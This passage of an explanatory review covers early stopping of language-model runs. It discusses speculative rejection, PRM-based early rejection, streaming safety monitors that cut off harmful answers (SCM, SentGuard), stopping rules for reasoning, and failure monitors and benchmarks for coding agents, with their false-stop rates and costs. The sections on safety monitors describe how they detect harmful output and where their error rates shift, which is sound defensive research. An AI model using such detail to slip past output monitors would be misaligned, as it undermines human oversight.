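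How much the signal grows may depend on how capable the agent is. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, failures were harder to detect in stronger models, with a within-task AUROC of 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The individual figures are unreliable because each model had only about 60 same-task pairs on average, but the much larger SWE-agent collection shows the same pattern. At turn 10, the AUROC was 0.64 for the smallest Llama model and 0.57 for the largest. If this continues, failures will become harder to detect early as agents improve.

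The other reply is that a hard task can be a good reason to stop. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and solves 90, then attempts 100 hard ones and solves 4. A monitor that stops every run on a hard task has a within-task AUROC of 0.5, yet it stops 96 of the 106 runs that would have failed (91% power) and only 4 of the 94 that would have succeeded (a 4% false-stop rate). This is an excellent monitor for saving compute, because a run on a hard task has a low continuation value whether or not it is going worse than other attempts at the same task.

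If the monitor detects nothing but task difficulty, watching the run is worthwhile only when the task description doesn't reveal how hard the task is. Otherwise, a filter that runs before the agent starts would save more. On the SWE-agent runs, a predictor that read only the issue and the repository name had a pooled AUROC of 0.60, and one that read the first five turns had 0.69, so the agent's early work added information. On SWE-rebench, EarlyEval predicted outcomes better before the run than the researchers' own predictors did from the first 20 turns.

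The example also shows that an overall false-stop rate can hide large differences between tasks. The rate is 4% overall, but 0% on easy tasks and 100% on hard ones, so a user who brings only hard tasks never gets an answer. And if the developer stops a run to retry the task, difficulty doesn't help it choose which attempts to stop, because the new attempt is at the same task.

### What no boundary can repair

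Suppose that, on a given task, the scores of failing and successful runs have the same joint distribution across all looks. Any boundary then stops both kinds of run equally often. If it is calibrated to stop 5% of successful runs, it also stops only 5% of failing runs, whatever the spending function, e-process or schedule of looks.

Weak signals are only slightly better. The table assumes one look, normally distributed scores with the same spread for both kinds of run, and a 5% false-stop rate among attempts at the same task:

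| Within-task AUROC | Failures caught |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.55 | 7% |
| 0.65 | 14% |
| 0.84 | 41% |
| 0.93 | 67% |

At an AUROC of 0.55, a monitor allowed to stop 20% of successful runs would still catch only 25% of failing ones. Checking a run more times helps only if the later scores contain new information.

Besides improving the verifier, a developer can try to get evidence earlier in the run. For example, the bug-reproducing test from the previous section could give the monitor something to measure at step 5, when it might otherwise have nothing until step 40.

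## What has early stopping achieved on text and reasoning?

A monitor that barely distinguishes good runs from bad ones will stop many good ones. Losing a good run does less harm when a system generates many answers to the same prompt and returns only one, because another good answer may survive.

### Dropping weak candidates

In *best-of-N* sampling, the model writes N complete answers, a *reward model* (a model that scores answers for qualities such as helpfulness) rates each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. Most of the compute goes into answers that nobody sees. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, reduced this waste by dropping low-scoring answers before they were finished. Their system starts with far more answers than the GPU (the processor that runs the model) has memory to finish. When memory is about to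 run out, the reward model scores the unfinished answers and the system drops a fixed share of them, such as the lowest-scoring half. It repeats this until the remaining answers are complete.

In one example, a Llama model wrote 1,000 answers to a single prompt, and the reward model scored each after 256 tokens and again at the end. Dropping every answer that scored below the eventual winner at 256 tokens would have saved about 85% of the tokens and returned the same answer. The winner's score at 256 tokens isn't known in advance, so the method drops a fixed share of the answers instead.

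With Llama-3-8B and one of the reward models, Speculative Rejection reached a score on one GPU that ordinary Best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach in similar time. GPT-4-Turbo, as an outside judge, preferred Speculative Rejection's answers to those of Best-of-120 in 66% of comparisons, averaged over three models. It preferred Best-of-3840's answers to those of Best-of-120 in 63%. The gain was smallest for a model that tends to write short answers, which leave less time for rejection.

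The error to control here is the chance of losing the best candidate, or every candidate close to it, rather than the false-stop rate. Suppose a round of rejection independently drops each good candidate with a probability of 50%. If ten candidates are good, the system loses all ten on about one prompt in 1,000, but if only one is good, it loses that one half the time. The false-stop rate is 50% in both cases, though only the second does real harm. Rejection by rank also never stops every candidate for a prompt, because it keeps half of them even if all are hopeless.

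Sun and colleagues give no limit on that chance, and they acknowledge that partial scores probably predict final scores better for some prompts than for others.

#### A bound on losing the best candidate

Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, do offer a bound. They work with *beam search*, in which a model extends N partial solutions by one reasoning step, a PRM scores the steps, and the best quarter each branch into four new candidates. Their change is to score each step after its first 32, 64 or 128 tokens and to finish only the best quarter. Their bound is:

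> P(losing the best candidate) ≤ (N − 1) × exp(−Δ²/(4σ²))

Δ is the smallest gap between the best candidate's expected partial score and any rival's, and σ measures the noise. With 16 candidates, the bound drops below 5% only if Δ is at least 4.8σ. If Δ is 2σ, the bound is 550%, which is too high to be informative.

The true risk may be much lower, because the derivation counts the best candidate as lost once a single rival overtakes it. With 16 candidates and four places, it takes four rivals to push it out. But there are several reasons not to rely on the formula:

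- It assumes that the expected partial scores put the best candidate first. A solution that opens with a clumsy but necessary set-up breaks this assumption, and less noise wouldn't help. Cheshmi and colleagues accept that the method may fail on tasks such as writing code with backtracking.
- They define σ as the noise in the final score once the partial score is known, while the bound needs the noise in the partial scores themselves.
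- The "final" score is the PRM's score at the end of the current step, which says nothing certain about the finished solution. Any weakness of PRMs at early steps carries over.
- The bound covers one step. Ten steps mean ten rounds of rejection, and a 5% risk in each would add up to 40% if the rounds were independent.

The claim that 32 to 64 tokens are enough rests on correlations between partial and full-step scores, which were about 0.78 at 32 tokens and above 0.9 at 64. Cheshmi and colleagues explain these with a simple model in which each token adds an independent amount to the score. The correlation after τ of L tokens is then √(τ/L), the same formula as for two looks at a clinical trial. By this formula, 0.78 at 32 tokens implies a step of 53 tokens, and 0.9 at 64 implies one of 79. The PRM would then be scoring 60% to 80% of the step, so we would expect its partial and full-step scores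 to agree closely.

Cheshmi and colleagues report that the method cuts compute by a factor of 1.4 to 9 without loss of accuracy. Their detailed results are more mixed. These are for 16 candidates on MATH-500:

| PRM scores the step after | Llama-3.2-3B: accuracy | Compute | Qwen2.5-3B: accuracy | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole step | 49.1% | 100% | 54.1% | 100% |
| 32 tokens | 44.6% | 83% | 51.4% | 86% |
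| 64 tokens | 48.7% | 71% | 55.6% | 65% |
| 128 tokens | 48.7% | 57% | 60.4% | 50% |

With a 32-token prefix, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points for both models at every number of candidates from 4 to 64. With a 64-token prefix, the claim roughly holds for 16 or more candidates. The eight- to ninefold savings on this benchmark came only with four or eight candidates and a 128-token prefix.

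Qwen's higher accuracy with early rejection is odd, because the same PRM chose between candidates based on less text. Cheshmi and colleagues suggest that early rejection makes room for new candidates, but both versions keep and branch the same number of candidates. Perhaps this PRM scores Qwen's full steps less accurately than their beginnings.

### Cutting off harmful text

A chatbot usually shows its answer while the model is still writing it. There are no rival candidates, so the ordinary false-stop rate matters again. Here, that rate is the share of harmless answers that the monitor cuts off.

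Most safety classifiers are trained on finished answers. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested such a classifier on unfinished answers, running it at every token. They also built the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM) to check unfinished answers, and FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompt-answer pairs, to train it.

FineHarm labels words by a rough rule. A language model marks the harmful sentences, and every noun, verb, adjective or similar content word in them counts as harmful. SCM is trained jointly on these labels and the label of the whole answer, which teaches it to treat a prefix as unfinished. It stops the answer once it has flagged k tokens. For every monitor that checked each token, the researchers tried k from 1 to 10 and kept the value with the best F1 score (a combined measure of missed harm and false alarms) on a validation set.

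The table shows the share of harmless answers that each classifier wrongly flagged:

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary classifier, one look at the end | Ordinary classifier, every token | SCM, every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.2% | 12.4% | 3.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| 7 billion | 6.7% | 36.8% | 2.3% |

This is a severe form of the repeated-looks problem, but the experiment can't separate its two causes. An ordinary classifier gets hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm, and it also reads fragments unlike anything in its training data. SCM's training addresses the second cause.

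The largest SCM detected 97% of harmful answers. It stopped them after an average of 18% of their tokens, and detected about half of them within the first 10%.

Choosing k by results on whole answers accounts for repeated looks, because a harmless answer that collects k flags anywhere counts as an error. But Li and colleagues set no limit on false stops, and a fixed k makes them more likely in longer answers. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one token in 1,000, independently, and k is 3. It then cuts off about 0.1% of harmless answers with 200 tokens and 32% of those with 2,000. These figures are only illustrative, because real flags cluster. Harmless answers in FineHarm average about 216 words, compared with 416 for harmful ones. SCM's 2.3% was therefore measured mostly on short answers, and a service that writes long harmless reports could see a higher rate.

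#### Judging by sentence

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the answer after each sentence or clause instead of after each token. Its monitor, a 4-billion-parameter model, reads the user's request and the answer so far. A buffer holds back each piece until the monitor approves it, while the chatbot writes the next one. An average answer of 160 tokens has 16 such pieces, so the monitor checks it 16 times instead of 160.

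The buffer avoids most of the delay from checking. Each check takes 36 milliseconds, so pausing the chatbot for all 16 checks would add 576 milliseconds. In a simulation where the checks ran while the chatbot kept writing, the total delay was 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens per second.

SentGuard's false-positive rate is a true whole-run rate, as it counts a harmless answer as an error if the monitor flags any prefix. The table compares it with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which checks every token:

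| Test set | SentGuard: false stops | Harmful answers caught within two sentences | Qwen3Guard-Stream: false stops | Harmful answers caught within two sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 7.9% | 84% | 10.8% | 77% |
| Safe-RLHF | 15.2% | 98% | 15.3% | 92% |
| XSTest | 4.6% | 92% | 3.8% | 90% |
| WildGuardTest | 4.5% | 89% | 4.0% | 53% |
| StreamSafe | 4.8% | 90% | 12.6% | 37% |

Yu and colleagues argue that judging single tokens causes frequent false alarms, but these results support that claim only weakly. The token-level monitor had fewer false stops on two of the five sets, and SentGuard's big advantage was on StreamSafe, which Yu and colleagues built and whose training portion they used to train SentGuard. The two monitors also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't show how much the sentence schedule contributed. SentGuard's advantage in detection speed is clearer.

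On average, SentGuard stopped harmful answers between 5% of the way through (on WildGuardTest, saving 451 tokens) and 27% (on BeaverTails, saving 64 tokens). The request, rather than the answer, may have triggered some of these stops. On Safe-RLHF, SentGuard flagged 96% of harmful answers at the first sentence, but it also cut off 15% of harmless ones.

SentGuard applies the same threshold at every sentence, and Yu and colleagues didn't derive it from a target error rate. The measured false-stop rate varies threefold between test sets and could be different on a new service's traffic.

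### Ending long reasoning

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer. Some of those tokens are wasted, either because the question has no answer or because the model has already found the answer.

#### Words of uncertainty

*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* deals with unanswerable questions, such as a word problem with a missing number. The null hypothesis is that the question is well-posed, so stopping on any well-posed question counts as a false stop, even if the model would have got the answer wrong.

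The evidence is the model's own wording. The researchers compared reasoning on school maths problems with reasoning on the same problems with necessary information removed, and found 102 telling phrases, such as "cannot determine" and "missing information". They then built two stopping rules that can be calibrated using only runs on well-posed questions.

The first rule treats the phrases as a *renewal process*, a series of events with random gaps between them. If the gaps on well-posed questions have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and N(t) phrases have appeared by token t, then for long runs this statistic is roughly standard normal:

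> Z(t) = (N(t) − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³)

Suppose μ and σ are both 200 tokens. After 2,000 tokens, the expected number of phrases is 10, with a standard deviation of 3.2. A run with 20 phrases has Z = 3.2. For ten looks and a total error of 5%, the rule tests each look at the 0.51% level. This gives a threshold of 2.57, so the rule stops this run.

The 0.51% comes from the *Šidák correction*, which treats the looks as independent and is therefore stricter than necessary. The correction can also be too lenient, because the researchers calculate the number of looks from the median length of the calibration runs, and half of those runs get at least that many. They describe the rule as an approximation.

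The second rule, Maxwise, divides the number of phrases by the prefix length at each look and records the highest value in each calibration run. With 200 runs and a 5% limit, it sets the threshold so that at most nine of these maxima exceed it. This is the calibrated maximum from earlier sections, and its guarantee holds on average over calibration samples.

The researchers calibrated both rules on ordinary school maths problems and tested them on other collections, averaging over 12 models:

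| Test set | Renewal: false stops | Unanswerable questions caught | Maxwise: false stops | Unanswerable questions caught | Tokens saved on them (Maxwise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC (similar problems) | 3.8% | 70% | 5.4% | 71% | 63% |
| UMWP (simpler problems) | 2.9% | 47% | 5.5% | 49% | 41% |
| MiP (harder problems) | 1.1% | 71% | 3.2% | 73% | 68% |
| MMLU (maths exams) | 0.8% | 66% | 2.6% | 75% | 70% |

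Power was lowest on UMWP because many runs ended before the first check at 250 tokens. Checking every 100 tokens made Maxwise more powerful, but it also stopped noticeably more runs on well-posed questions.

The choice of signal mattered more than the stopping rule. One classifier read the hidden activations of Qwen3-14B, and its threshold was set from its highest output on each well-posed calibration run. It wrongly stopped about 40% of the well-posed questions in both MiP and MMLU, compared with 6% for Maxwise. The phrases worked less well outside mathematics, where the two rules caught only 25% to 32% of the unanswerable questions in two science sets.

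It may be possible to catch many of these questions before reasoning starts. The researchers removed the context from 50 science questions, and GPT-5.4 Pro judged 43 of them unanswerable from the text alone. They didn't test how often the model would reject a well-posed question.

#### Provisional answers

The best evidence that a model has already found the answer is the provisional answer it gives when interrupted. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) interrupt the reasoning at up to 14 points and ask for one. In one example, Qwen3-32B had to work out a person's age from a ratio. The correct answer was 109, and the model's provisional answers were 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. It had the correct answer after 512 tokens but reasoned for another 548.

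Stopping early is a mistake if the provisional answer is wrong but the model would have been right at the end. Dong and colleagues limit these mistakes as a share of *all* questions, which is looser than limiting the false-stop rate. If full reasoning solves 60% of the questions, a 5% limit allows the method to lose one success in twelve. Their method always returns an answer, whereas Lee and colleagues' pair of e-processes can also abandon a run.

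Dong and colleagues compare two kinds of rule. A *static budget* cuts every run off after the same number of tokens, so it has one look and uses all its permitted error there. *LearnStop* is a small classifier that uses the provisional answer's confidence, how long the answer has stayed the same, the tokens used so far, and words such as "wait" that suggest backtracking. It learns to predict whether stopping now would lose a correct answer that the full run would have reached, so a question the model would get wrong either way counts as safe to stop.

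Both rules must pass the same test on questions with known answers. The developer starts with the most cautious setting and tries less cautious ones until one fails. With 250 calibration questions and a 5% limit, a setting passes if it loses at most six questions. The risk is within the limit with 95% confidence, however many times the rule checks whether to stop. This holds only for questions like those used for calibration. When Dong and colleagues applied calibrated rules to a different benchmark, each kind of rule exceeded the limit in 18 of 44 cases.

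These are the token savings for Qwen3-32B with a 5% limit:

| Questions | Wrong even with full reasoning | Static budget saves | LearnStop saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3% | 34% | 51% |
| MATH-500 | 6% | 18% | 29% |
| MMLU-Pro (exams in many subjects) | 18% | 33% | 19% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 37% | 5% | 19% |

On GSM8K, LearnStop, which stops when it recognises a finished answer, used 49% fewer tokens per correct answer, but accuracy fell from 96.8% to 93.9%. E-valuator, which abandons runs that look likely to fail, saved 11% on its best dataset. The models and tasks differ, but it makes sense that recognising a finished answer is easier than predicting a failure.

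LearnStop, the learned rule, does better than a static token budget when right answers settle at very different times. On GPQA-Diamond, one in ten of the questions that the Qwen3 models get right settles only after about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens. A static budget has to be long enough for those questions, while LearnStop can end other runs sooner. The static budget does better on MMLU-Pro, where right answers settle earlier and the models get many questions wrong anyway. Stopping early can't lose a question the model would have got wrong, and the budget shortens every such run that exceeds it, even when the signals LearnStop relies on are confusing.

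Over 15 combinations of models and tasks, the average saving was 22.7% for LearnStop and 20.5% for a static token budget. Dong and colleagues also tested four simpler signals, such as confidence alone, and even the best of the four did worse than the static budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. Anyone who measures savings only against full reasoning may therefore credit a signal with savings that a static token budget would also have achieved.

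The better rule also changed at least once in 8 of the 15 combinations as the limit rose from 5% to 20%. If each interruption requires paying to resend the reasoning to the model, at a quarter of the price of new tokens, LearnStop with 14 looks saves nothing on GSM8K or MMLU-Pro, while the static budget still saves about a quarter. Dong and colleagues recommend testing both rules on the developer's own questions and using the cheaper one that passes, which saved 23.7% on average.

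### Which methods limit an error over the whole run

| Method | Error that matters | What determines the stopping rule | Limit on the error over a whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative Rejection | Losing the best candidate | A fixed share dropped when memory fills | None |
| Early rejection with a PRM | Losing the best candidate | A fixed share dropped at each step | None; a theoretical bound for each step |
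| SCM | Cutting off a harmless answer | The k with the best F1 score | None, but measured |
| SentGuard | Cutting off a harmless answer | One threshold for every sentence | None, but measured |
| Renewal rule | Stopping a well-posed question | A normal approximation, corrected for the number of looks | Approximate |
| Maxwise | Stopping a well-posed question | The highest score in each calibration run | At most 5% on average |
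| Static budget and LearnStop | Losing a right answer | A test on calibration questions | At most 5% of all questions, with 95% confidence |

Only the reasoning methods start from a permitted error, but the other two uses could do so too. SCM's count of flagged tokens never falls, so an answer's final count is also its maximum. A developer with 1,000 finished harmless answers could choose the smallest k that at most 38 of them reach, and have 95% confidence that the false-stop rate on similar answers is at most 5%. The same method works for SentGuard, using the highest score each harmless answer receives at any sentence.

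For Speculative Rejection, the developer would generate every candidate to the end on a few hundred prompts, replay the rejections, and count how often they discard the answer that the reward model ranks first. If that happens too often, the system should reject a smaller share each time. Counting only the prompts where the surviving answer is noticeably worse than the one rejected would be better still, since losing the best of several near-equal answers does no harm.

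## What has early stopping achieved on agent runs?

Coding agents often work longest on the tasks they fail. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, compared recorded runs of three agents on SWE-bench Verified, counting each thought, action and result as a separate step:

| Agent | Average steps, successful runs | Average steps, failed runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
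| OpenHands | 54 | 99 | 82.5% |
| SWE-agent | 152 | 180 | 18.5% |
| Prometheus | 147 | 221 | 50.7% |

Failed runs therefore use more than their share of the compute, but a plain step limit is too crude a way to stop them. SWE-agent's longest successful run took 447 steps and its longest failed run took 377, so a limit high enough to let every successful run finish would not have stopped any failed run. Failing agents are also often working in the right place, since between 59% and 67% of the failed runs edited every file that the reference fix changes.

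### A small monitor for long runs

FailFast is a 0.6-billion-parameter monitor that Wang and colleagues published in August 2026. It reads the task description and the agent's latest steps, and it never stops a run before step 20. The researchers trained it to predict the run's final outcome and the share of initially failing tests that passed at that point in the run. To measure that share, they replayed each training run's commands and tested the code as it changed.

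Wang and colleagues compared it with a rule that looks only at run length and with AgentStop, a method designed to save energy on consumer devices (Pham, Katevas and colleagues, *AgentStop*, 2026). AgentStop feeds token probabilities, token counts and signs of repetition into a set of decision trees. The original version decides once, at or before step 10, whether to stop the run. When Wang and colleagues let it check throughout the run, it caught many more failures.

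They trained FailFast only on runs by Qwen3.6-27B and tested it on four models, with five runs on each of 100 new tasks. These are the results for a 5% target. The false-stop rates follow from the reported numbers of stops and their precision:

| Model | FailFast: false-stop rate | FailFast: failures caught | Tokens saved: FailFast | AgentStop, adapted | Run length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
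| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.0% | 35% | 15.7% | 10.2% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.8% | 31% | 20.4% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.0% | 27% | 14.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.7% | 23% | 16.0% | – | 12.0% |

(AgentStop can't monitor Gemini, because Google's interface doesn't reveal the token probabilities.)

The false-stop rates are close to the target partly because Wang and colleagues chose the thresholds using the monitor's predictions on the test runs themselves. They report nearly the same results when they chose and tested the thresholds on separate tasks.

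Stopping runs based on length alone achieved more than half of FailFast's savings in every row, so a well-chosen step limit provides part of the monitor's benefit. FailFast's main advantage is that it catches failures earlier. On Qwen3.5-9B, all three rules caught about 35% of the failures, but FailFast's earlier stops saved around 50% more tokens.

Much of the monitor's performance also comes from the task description. Wang and colleagues removed the agent's recent steps from the input, which left the monitor with little beyond the description and the step number. On Qwen3.6-27B, this lowered the share of failures caught from 31% to 23%. On Qwen3.5-9B, with a monitor trained on that model's own runs, the share fell only from 39.8% to 39.0%. This fits the earlier finding that monitors mostly recognise hard tasks. The recent steps mattered more at looser limits. With a 15% target on Qwen3.6-27B,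 removing them lowered the share of failures caught from 58% to 45%.

### What a retry changes

If the agent tries again after a stop, the benefit depends on the retry's chance of success, as the first section explained. Wang and colleagues measured this by actually running the retries. With a 25% target on Qwen3.6-27B, FailFast stopped 194 of 500 runs. Of these, 80 would have succeeded and 114 would have failed, so the realised false-stop rate was 24%. Their method, RestartSmart, then started a fresh attempt that could reuse the old code edits, and they compared it with a cold restart, which starts from nothing:

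| What happens to the 194 runs | Solved, of the 80 good runs | Solved, of the 114 failing runs | Solved, of all 194 | Success rate over all 500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They continue | 80 | 0 | 41% | 66.6% |
| Cold restart | 58 | 23 | 42% | 66.8% |
| Restart with old edits | 73 | 33 | 55% | 71.8% |

The runs that FailFast stopped had a 41% chance of success on average. Cold restarts did no better, so stopping and restarting gained one solved task. Restarting with the old edits did clearly better than a cold restart.

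A useful retry makes a high false-stop rate acceptable because most wrongly stopped runs succeed when retried. RestartSmart lost only 7 of the 80 good runs it stopped, or 2% of all successful runs. Without retries, the much stricter 5% target loses 16 good runs. Loosening the target from 10% to 25% stopped another 47 good runs and another 38 failing ones. When retries had the old edits available, this lost two more successes and rescued twelve more failures. With cold restarts, it lost ten more successes and rescued eight more failures, so the looser target reduced the total number of successes.

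After the alarm, the agent keeps working until it has made an edit and then gone five steps without another, so that the saved edits aren't half finished. Stopping right at the alarm lost 15 of the 80 good runs, compared with 7 when the agent was allowed to continue this way. The agent then starts a new attempt from the original code, with no memory of the old conversation. It gets a command for viewing, applying or removing the old edits, and a warning that they may be wrong. Wang and colleagues had first considered giving the agent a written summary of the old attempt, but found that this tied it to the same faulty reasoning.

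Restarting in this way used 43.8% more tokens than running every task once, or about a third more per solved task. Its advantage over a cold restart is well established only for Qwen3.6-27B. For the other two models tested, the differences were about two percentage points and could be due to chance. The statistical tests also treat all 500 runs as independent, although each task was run five times, so the true uncertainty is larger than the reported intervals suggest.

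### Correcting a run instead of ending it

A monitor could also warn the agent and let it continue. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested two simple versions of this. When a small critic model estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The system could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions.

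The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks, but the interventions often lowered success rates. On HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%, depending on the version of the intervention. GLM-4.7 lost at most four points from 70%. On GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that need web searches and other tools, every version lowered every model's success rate.

The sign of the effect depends on two rates. The *recovery rate* is the share of failing runs that the intervention turns into successes, and the *disruption rate* is the share of successful runs that it turns into failures:

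> gain = failure share × recovery rate − success share × disruption rate

The gain is positive only if the share of runs that fail without intervention is greater than:

> disruption rate / (recovery rate + disruption rate)

In a pilot with 50 household tasks from ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. Interventions rescued about 12% of the failing runs and disrupted about 56% of the successful ones, so intervening would break even at a failure rate of 0.56/0.68, or 82%. The actual failure rate was higher, so the formula predicted a gain. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version with a clear effect raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. A pilot like this needs few runs, but its estimates are imprecise. At a success rate of about 11%, one pass over 50 tasks gives only five or six successes for estimating the disruption rate.

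The same formula explains the restart results. A cold restart turned 23 of Qwen3.6-27B's 167 failing runs (14%) into successes and 22 of its 333 successful runs (6.6%) into failures. At those rates, restarting breaks even when 32% of runs fail. The model failed 33% of the time, so the net gain was one run. When the old edits were available after the restart, the break-even point was 10%.

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the agent's ability to use a correction matters more than the critic's accuracy. They calculate that even perfect prediction would have added only four to eight percentage points. They may well be right, but the AUROC of 0.94 probably overstates how good the critic was, because it covers individual steps from only 21 held-out tasks. The 60% threshold also wasn't tied to an error rate for whole runs, and a good run of 15 actions could have many chances to trigger a false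 alarm. Calibrating on each successful run's highest score would have reduced the number of good runs that the critic disturbed, but it couldn't have made the corrections more useful.

Intervening during a run may be more likely to hurt stronger agents. Wang and colleagues also tested a system in which Claude Sonnet 4 gives the agent advice during the run. With this advice, the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 48.2% to 52.4%, while that of Qwen3.6-27B fell from 66.6% to 63.4%. Each change is about as large as chance could plausibly produce.

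Accurate warnings alone are thus weak evidence that a monitor will help. *PrefixGuard* (2026) reports a monitor that ranked failing runs better than a prompted judge and every other method compared, across 24 combinations of benchmark and warning period. The paper leaves open how well the monitor works on new tasks and agents, and whether acting on its warnings improves results.

### When a monitor pays for itself

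Monitoring also costs money. Liang and colleagues, whose monitor StopLoss checks a run at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on, compare total spending with the number of tasks still solved. Suppose that running every task to the end costs C and solves S tasks. Let g be the share of C that stopping avoids, m the monitor's cost as a share of C, and r the false-stop rate. The monitored system then spends C(1 − g + m) and solves S(1 − r) tasks, so:

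> cost per solved task with monitor / cost per solved task without = (1 − g + m)/(1 − r)

This is below 1 exactly when **g > m + r**. The execution cost saved has to exceed the monitoring cost plus the false-stop rate. In the table, g follows from the reported costs except in the third row, where Liang and colleagues state it:

| Benchmark and agent | Monitor | Saved (g) | Monitoring (m) | False stops (r) | m + r | Change in cost per solved task |
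|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | 7.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% | −4.5% |
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 18% | 117% | 8.2% | 125% | +116.8% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 as judge | 16.0% | 44.9% | 4.3% | 49.2% | +34.7% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | 46% | 0.9% | 27.8% | 28.7% | −24.2% |

The 425 runs in the first row cost $28.44. StopLoss added $0.44, while GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge would have added $33.20, more than the runs themselves. Opus 5 had the highest AUC of any monitor in the study, 0.747, but still raised the cost per solved task by a third. On the Pro tasks, where Claude Sonnet's runs were more expensive, the same judge lowered that cost by 26.5%.

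StopLoss achieved the 4.5% saving by stopping only nine of the 425 runs. In a slightly larger set that includes those 425, it correctly stopped eight runs that would have failed, and three of them accounted for two thirds of the cost avoided. Without those three, the result would probably have been close to break-even.

Liang and colleagues describe two cases that show how similar a right and a wrong stop can look. Both runs scored above the stopping threshold of 0.876. A run on SymPy, a mathematics library, scored 0.894 at step 17 while the agent was still investigating nested sums. It would have failed, and stopping it saved $0.23 of the $0.31 that the full run would have cost. A run on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, scored 0.955 at step 20 because the agent was struggling with a stuck terminal, but it would have succeeded if allowed to continue.

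#### What a lost solution is worth

The break-even condition values a lost solution at only the average cost of producing one. On Verified, StopLoss saved about $1.55 after subtracting its own cost and lost three working fixes, or 52 cents saved per lost fix. On Pro, it saved roughly $10.60 and lost 40 of 144 fixes, or 27 cents per lost fix, which is less than most people would pay to have a bug fixed.

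If a solved task is worth v times its average cost, the condition becomes:

> g > m + v × r

On Pro, this fails once v exceeds about 1.6, even though the cost per solved task fell by 24%. The plain condition suits a developer with a large supply of interchangeable tasks and a fixed budget, such as someone collecting successful runs as training data. The false-stop rate should matter much more to someone who needs a particular bug fixed.

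### One target, very different false-stop rates

Liang and colleagues set every monitor's threshold for a 5% false-stop rate and then left it alone. They also trained StopLoss on three different base models. These are the false-stop rates they measured:

| Monitor | Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StopLoss (Qwen2.5-7B) | 1.0% | 27.8% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
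| StopLoss (Qwen3-8B) | 2.3% | 16.0% | 0.3% | 16.8% |
| StopLoss (Qwen2.5-Coder-7B) | 1.0% | 25.7% | 0.0% | 10.3% |
| Three prompted judges | 8.2–10.5% | 12.5–20.8% | 0.9–4.3% | 2.8–16.8% |

Every monitor stopped a larger share of good runs on Pro than on Verified. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs and a shift in scores caused the jump from 1.0% to 27.8%.

Most of the increase in false stops must come from higher scores, because the extra checks on longer runs can't explain most of it. If each check is equally likely to stop a good run, and three checks, the median on Verified, stop 1.0% of good runs, the four on Pro would stop 1.3%. Even a 100-step run with 32 checks would have only a 10% chance of a false stop. A monitor calibrated on one benchmark therefore needs recalibrating on the next, even if the runs there aren't longer.

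The Claude columns show a milder form of the problem. Claude's calibration runs, 51 from Verified and 25 from Pro, gave one threshold for both benchmarks. With that threshold, the main version of StopLoss stopped no runs on Verified and exceeded the target on Pro. Separate thresholds would probably have suited both benchmarks better.

### Cheaper benchmarks

Early stopping is easier when a run is needed only for its score. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of testing one frontier model on SWE-bench Verified at $715 to $935, and development teams repeat such tests dozens of times. EarlyEval stops a run once it can predict the outcome with enough confidence, then records the prediction as the result. It uses one classifier to predict success and another to predict failure, each with its own threshold. Both are trained on other agents' runs on the same tasks.

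On SWE-bench Verified, with both thresholds at 0.95, EarlyEval stopped 35% of the runs and saved 26% of the steps. Out of every 1,000 runs, it predicted success for about 204, of which 12 would have failed, and failure for 144, of which 5 would have succeeded. These errors partly cancel, so the average model's score rose by only 0.8 percentage points. Of 16 models, 13 kept their exact rank and the other three moved by one place. Lowering the thresholds to 0.75 saved 63% of the steps, but the scores were off by 4.1 points on average.

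The results were somewhat weaker on two other benchmarks. EarlyEval saved 18% to 25% of the steps on TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and 23% on Toolathlon (tasks that need many tools). Between 59% and 70% of the agents kept their exact rank. On Toolathlon, the success classifier's confidence was almost never high enough to stop a run, so the savings came from predicting failures.

The ranking of the best agents should be treated with more caution than these averages suggest. In every test, early stopping affected the scores of the top three agents less favorably, on average, than those of the whole field. On SWE-bench Verified they lost 0.2 to 1.4 points, while the average model gained 0.8. This would be expected if the classifiers were trained on weaker agents, because they would tend to predict failure on a task that every earlier agent failed, even when a new agent is about to solve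 it. Teams often run a benchmark to find out whether their new agent can solve such tasks.

#### Stopping at missed milestones

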